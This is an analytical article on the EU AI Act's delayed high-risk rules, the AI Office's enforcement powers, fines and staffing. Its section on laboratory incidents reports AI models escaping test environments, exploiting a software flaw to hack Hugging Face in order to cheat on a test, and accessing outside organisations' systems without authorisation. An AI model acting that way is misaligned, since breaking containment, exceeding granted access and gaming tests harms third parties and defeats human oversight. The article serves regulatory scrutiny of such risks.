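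The postponement nearly came too late. Parliament agreed its position on 26 March 2026 and began negotiations with the Council the same day. The last round was planned for 28 April, but the talks were still in difficulty when Puggioni's interview appeared on 7 May. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus digitale sull'IA* (2026) records that Parliament approved the final text on 16 June. The law entered into force six days before the old deadline. The legislators had been unusually fast, and Caroli's worst case did not happen. Even so, the proposal, which Viola said would reduce uncertainty, left companies unsure through the winter and spring whether to prepare for August.

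The negotiators also removed the link between the deadlines and the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started early if the Commission decided that enough standards and other support were available. Companies would then have had six months' notice for the listed areas and a year for regulated products, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. According to Bird & Bird's *EU Digital Omnibus*, Germany and the Czech Republic had asked for something similar, a one-year delay with duties starting only after the standards were published.

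The link follows from Viola's argument, but it had practical problems. A company could not plan for a date that depended on a future Commission decision, and six months was half the time DIGITALEUROPE said its members needed. Another problem, according to Caroli, was that a company that wanted the latest possible date would do its best to slow down the standards. Allied for Startups, a lobby group, asked for "clear, fixed timelines". The final law made the two latest dates fixed, which solved the planning problem. However, the rules will now start on those dates even if the standards are ready earlier or are still unfinished.

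### The standards in late 2026

One standard, EN 18286, is ready. It describes the quality management system required of high-risk AI providers, meaning their internal procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining a system. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything", but also called it one of the first building blocks. The CV-software firm can use it to organise its checks. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging have yet to follow, and in October Marcelin listed all the rest as still in development.

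If DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of 12 months is right, a standard had to be referenced in the Official Journal by 2 December 2026 to be useful for the rules that start a year later. Only EN 18286 met that date, unless others were added in the six weeks after Marcelin's update. The equivalent date for regulated products is 2 August 2027.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to speed up standard-setting in general, with clearer deadlines, clearer rules on common specifications and the use of interim drafts as evidence of compliance. Parliament and Council still have to agree. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, has asked the Commission to make the drafting of the AI standards more transparent. Her request is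 reasonable, since the committees drafting the standards will largely decide what "sufficiently representative" data means in practice, but more openness could slow their work.

If the remaining standards are late again, companies can argue for a second postponement on the same grounds Viola accepted for the first. A second delay would require another law. The AI Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so at that speed the Commission would have to propose the new law by about the end of March 2027.

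## The AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models

In February 2024, before the European Parliament had voted on the AI Act, Viola explained at a DIGITALEUROPE conference in Brussels why the AI Office belonged in his department, DG CONNECT. He said the Office would work alongside the department's supercomputing branch and the teams that enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on the conduct of the largest digital companies. Those enforcement teams, he said, had "plenty of experts in algorithms". Greenacre (2024), in *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*, gave a planned staff of around 100.

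The Office would also support the European AI industry. Viola justified this dual role by citing the need "to always look at the two sides of the coin". He said start-ups were already using the EU's supercomputers and that he wanted large companies to join them. He also spoke of using and testing generative AI in fields such as genomics and climate modelling.

Viola appears to have said nothing publicly about the August 2026 powers, about fines or about the Office's staffing since his cheerful remarks on recruitment in September 2024. The Commission's position on these subjects comes from Virkkunen, spokesmen, unnamed officials and published guidance.

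### A year of dialogue

From August 2025, companies developing the most capable models had to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce the models' systemic risks. In the year before its powers began, the AI Office collected information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how to better assess and reduce these risks. The European Commission's public FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". They were to continue after August 2026 and perhaps intensify, and the AI Office would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

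Much of the dialogue concerned the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that turns the Act's duties into more specific commitments on transparency, copyright and safety. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, much as makers of high-risk systems can use harmonised standards. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

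Companies can legally refuse to sign. However, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories get more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

The dialogues had limited success with the companies that mattered most. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, even the summary of training data, which was already mandatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

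### How a case would run

The AI Office can start a case on its own initiative or after a tip. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

The Office's first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91 of the Act, though it may talk to the provider beforehand. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and the deadline. The Office can ask for technical documentation, for example, or the provider's reports on its model's risks.

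The Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the provider's answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally warns it of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. For example, if a provider reports and documents tests showing that its model refuses to help anyone make a chemical weapon, the Office can use this access to try other prompts and see whether the model still refuses.

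Under Article 93, the Office can then request corrective measures, such as completing documentation or adding a safeguard against a particular risk. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct. A settlement could make a model safer much sooner than a court battle would, but it would leave open whether the company had broken the law.

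The most drastic measure is to make the provider restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. This would work well for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch off access, but badly for one that people can download, because the copies would remain on their computers.

A fine for breaching the main duties comes at the end of this sequence, but other fines can come earlier. Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a provider that refuses a request for information, answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly, denies access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a corrective measure. A provider could be fined for denying access even if its model is safe. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

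The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below that threshold the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies (7.5% for a provider with a turnover of €200 million), although any fine has to be proportionate.

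Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Article 101 has no such lower tier, and the figures match those in Article 99 for misleading a national authority. A lower fine for refusal than for breaching the main duties would give a company with something to hide a reason to refuse.

The percentage is lower than the maximum under the DSA (6%) or the GDPR (4%). But the Commission imposes these fines itself, so a slow national regulator cannot delay them.

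### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week, and on 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies. Some accounts mistakenly give the date of that statement as the date of the requests. An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a spokesman told the news service MLex that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

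Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets of questions from the Commission. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including the summary of training data that large providers had been slow to share. A smaller, selected group of leading developers received questions about safety. The Commission asked them how they prevented people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

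Virkkunen said that some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal conversations save time for a small office but give the Commission less protection, because Article 101 penalizes false answers to formal requests and contains no similar penalty for false answers in voluntary meetings.

In May, Christoph suggested that the Office send requests to every signatory of the code soon after 2 August rather than wait for something to go wrong. This would make the requests routine and reveal gaps early. The Office's approach to copyright was fairly close to this advice, but safety problems had already occurred.

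### The laboratory incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and did so to cheat on their test. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in a cybersecurity test.

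The systemic risks the Act covers include loss of control and cyberattacks, so critics expected a quick response. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained at the end of July that Europe had met the OpenAI incident with "silence". According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI notified the EU after publishing the post.

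The Office first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily. It judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Virkkunen revealed this in October at a summit in Dublin. She said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and promised "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, which was the closest the Commission came to answering the complaint about its pace.

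By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceeding or fine against any model provider. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Among other things, the Commission had asked whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisation.

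It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is not clear that an unintended escape counts as such testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

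This argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU, because its provider then had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to show that this duty starts during development. The requirement that companies notify the Commission while still developing one of the most capable models gives some support for that view, but reporting that a model exists is a much narrower duty than keeping it from escaping.

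If the exemption applies, the Act has a serious gap, because a model with strong hacking skills may be most dangerous before its release. The Commission could fine a company for lying about a pre-release incident but not for the incident itself.

The pace so far is normal for the Commission. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months. None of the early DSA cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office opens a case in December or January, it will have moved at about the same speed. But companies replace their models quickly, so a fine two years from now could concern a model that nobody uses any more, although it might still change how the company tests the next one.

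Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months, ending on 2 February 2027 at the latest, would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI helped organise an open letter calling for active use of the powers.

### Does the Office have enough people?

Published staff figures differ because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Around 100 | The whole AI Office | Plan in February 2024 |
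| 145 | The whole AI Office, in six teams | In post, July 2026 |
| 38 | AI safety team | In post, July 2026 |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Reported in July 2026 |
| 34 | Regulation and compliance team | In post, July 2026 |
| 38 | Additional posts for enforcement | Proposed, subject to the EU's 2027 budget |
| 160 | Staff supervising general-purpose models | Recommended for 2030 |

Stan's figure of 36 people and the figure of 38 that a Commission official gave Soares probably refer to the same AI safety team. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that the team had more than 40 members, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Different dates or definitions of staff could explain such small differences.

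The 38 additional posts are separate, and the matching number is a coincidence. McNeil (2026), in the Associated Press report *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, presented them as an expansion already under way, but Soares reported that they still depended on the 2027 budget. Her account is more specific, so it is safer to treat the posts as a budget request than as staff already hired.

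Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone. The relevant comparison is with the Office's safety and compliance teams, not its total staff of 145. Those teams had 72 people between them in July and would have 110 if all 38 new posts went to them. The compliance team must also deal with other parts of the Act, including the AI systems that the Omnibus transferred to the Office.

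Seventy-two people can send questionnaires, read the replies and probably run one or two serious investigations, but they would struggle to evaluate every leading model themselves. Touzet, who put the number working on enforcement at only about 35, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies that make the most capable models. This is sensible, though it would leave less time for copyright, on which the Office has written to far more companies.

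Outside help partly makes up for the shortage. The Office can call on the Scientific Panel and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports DG CONNECT. But few people anywhere are qualified to test a frontier model, as Christoph points out, and the companies the Office supervises want to hire the same people.

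Viola said in 2024 that the Office could draw on colleagues in the platform teams. They know how to investigate a large technology company, but they have their own cases, and an expert in recommendation algorithms cannot necessarily judge whether a model could escape from a test environment. The request for 38 more posts suggests that sharing staff has not been enough.

### One department for promotion and enforcement

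Viola's department, DG CONNECT, wants European AI companies to grow and gives some of them time on its supercomputers, but it also has to investigate them if they break the rules. A fine or sales restriction on Mistral, the French model developer, for example, would hurt a company whose success would help DG CONNECT show that its industrial policy works. Only about half of the AI Office's staff are in the safety and compliance teams. The other four teams include one for AI innovation and one for excellence in AI and robotics.

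Viola's strongest reason for combining the tasks is expertise. People who help companies train models on public supercomputers learn how training works and what it costs, and can use that knowledge to help colleagues judge whether a company's safety report is plausible. A separate agency would have had to compete for the same scarce specialists, and setting it up would have taken longer than the Act's schedule allowed.

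But this argument supports letting the two groups work together, not giving them the same boss. If a funding programme and an investigation need the same engineers, the companies and governments that want the programme will press the director-general to favour it. Keeping the teams apart within the department helps only with decisions that don't reach him.

Moving enforcement to another Commission department would not remove political pressure either, because the Commission as a whole would still impose the fines. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Only an authority outside the Commission would have some protection from both kinds of pressure, and the Act did not create one.

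So far there is no evidence that the Office has favoured European companies, and it sent its first requests to companies in Europe, the United States and Asia. But favouritism would be hard to detect because it would mostly consist of cases the Office never opened. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions or those it excused because they were already in dialogue. Publishing the names would at least let outsiders check whether Mistral and OpenAI were on the same list.
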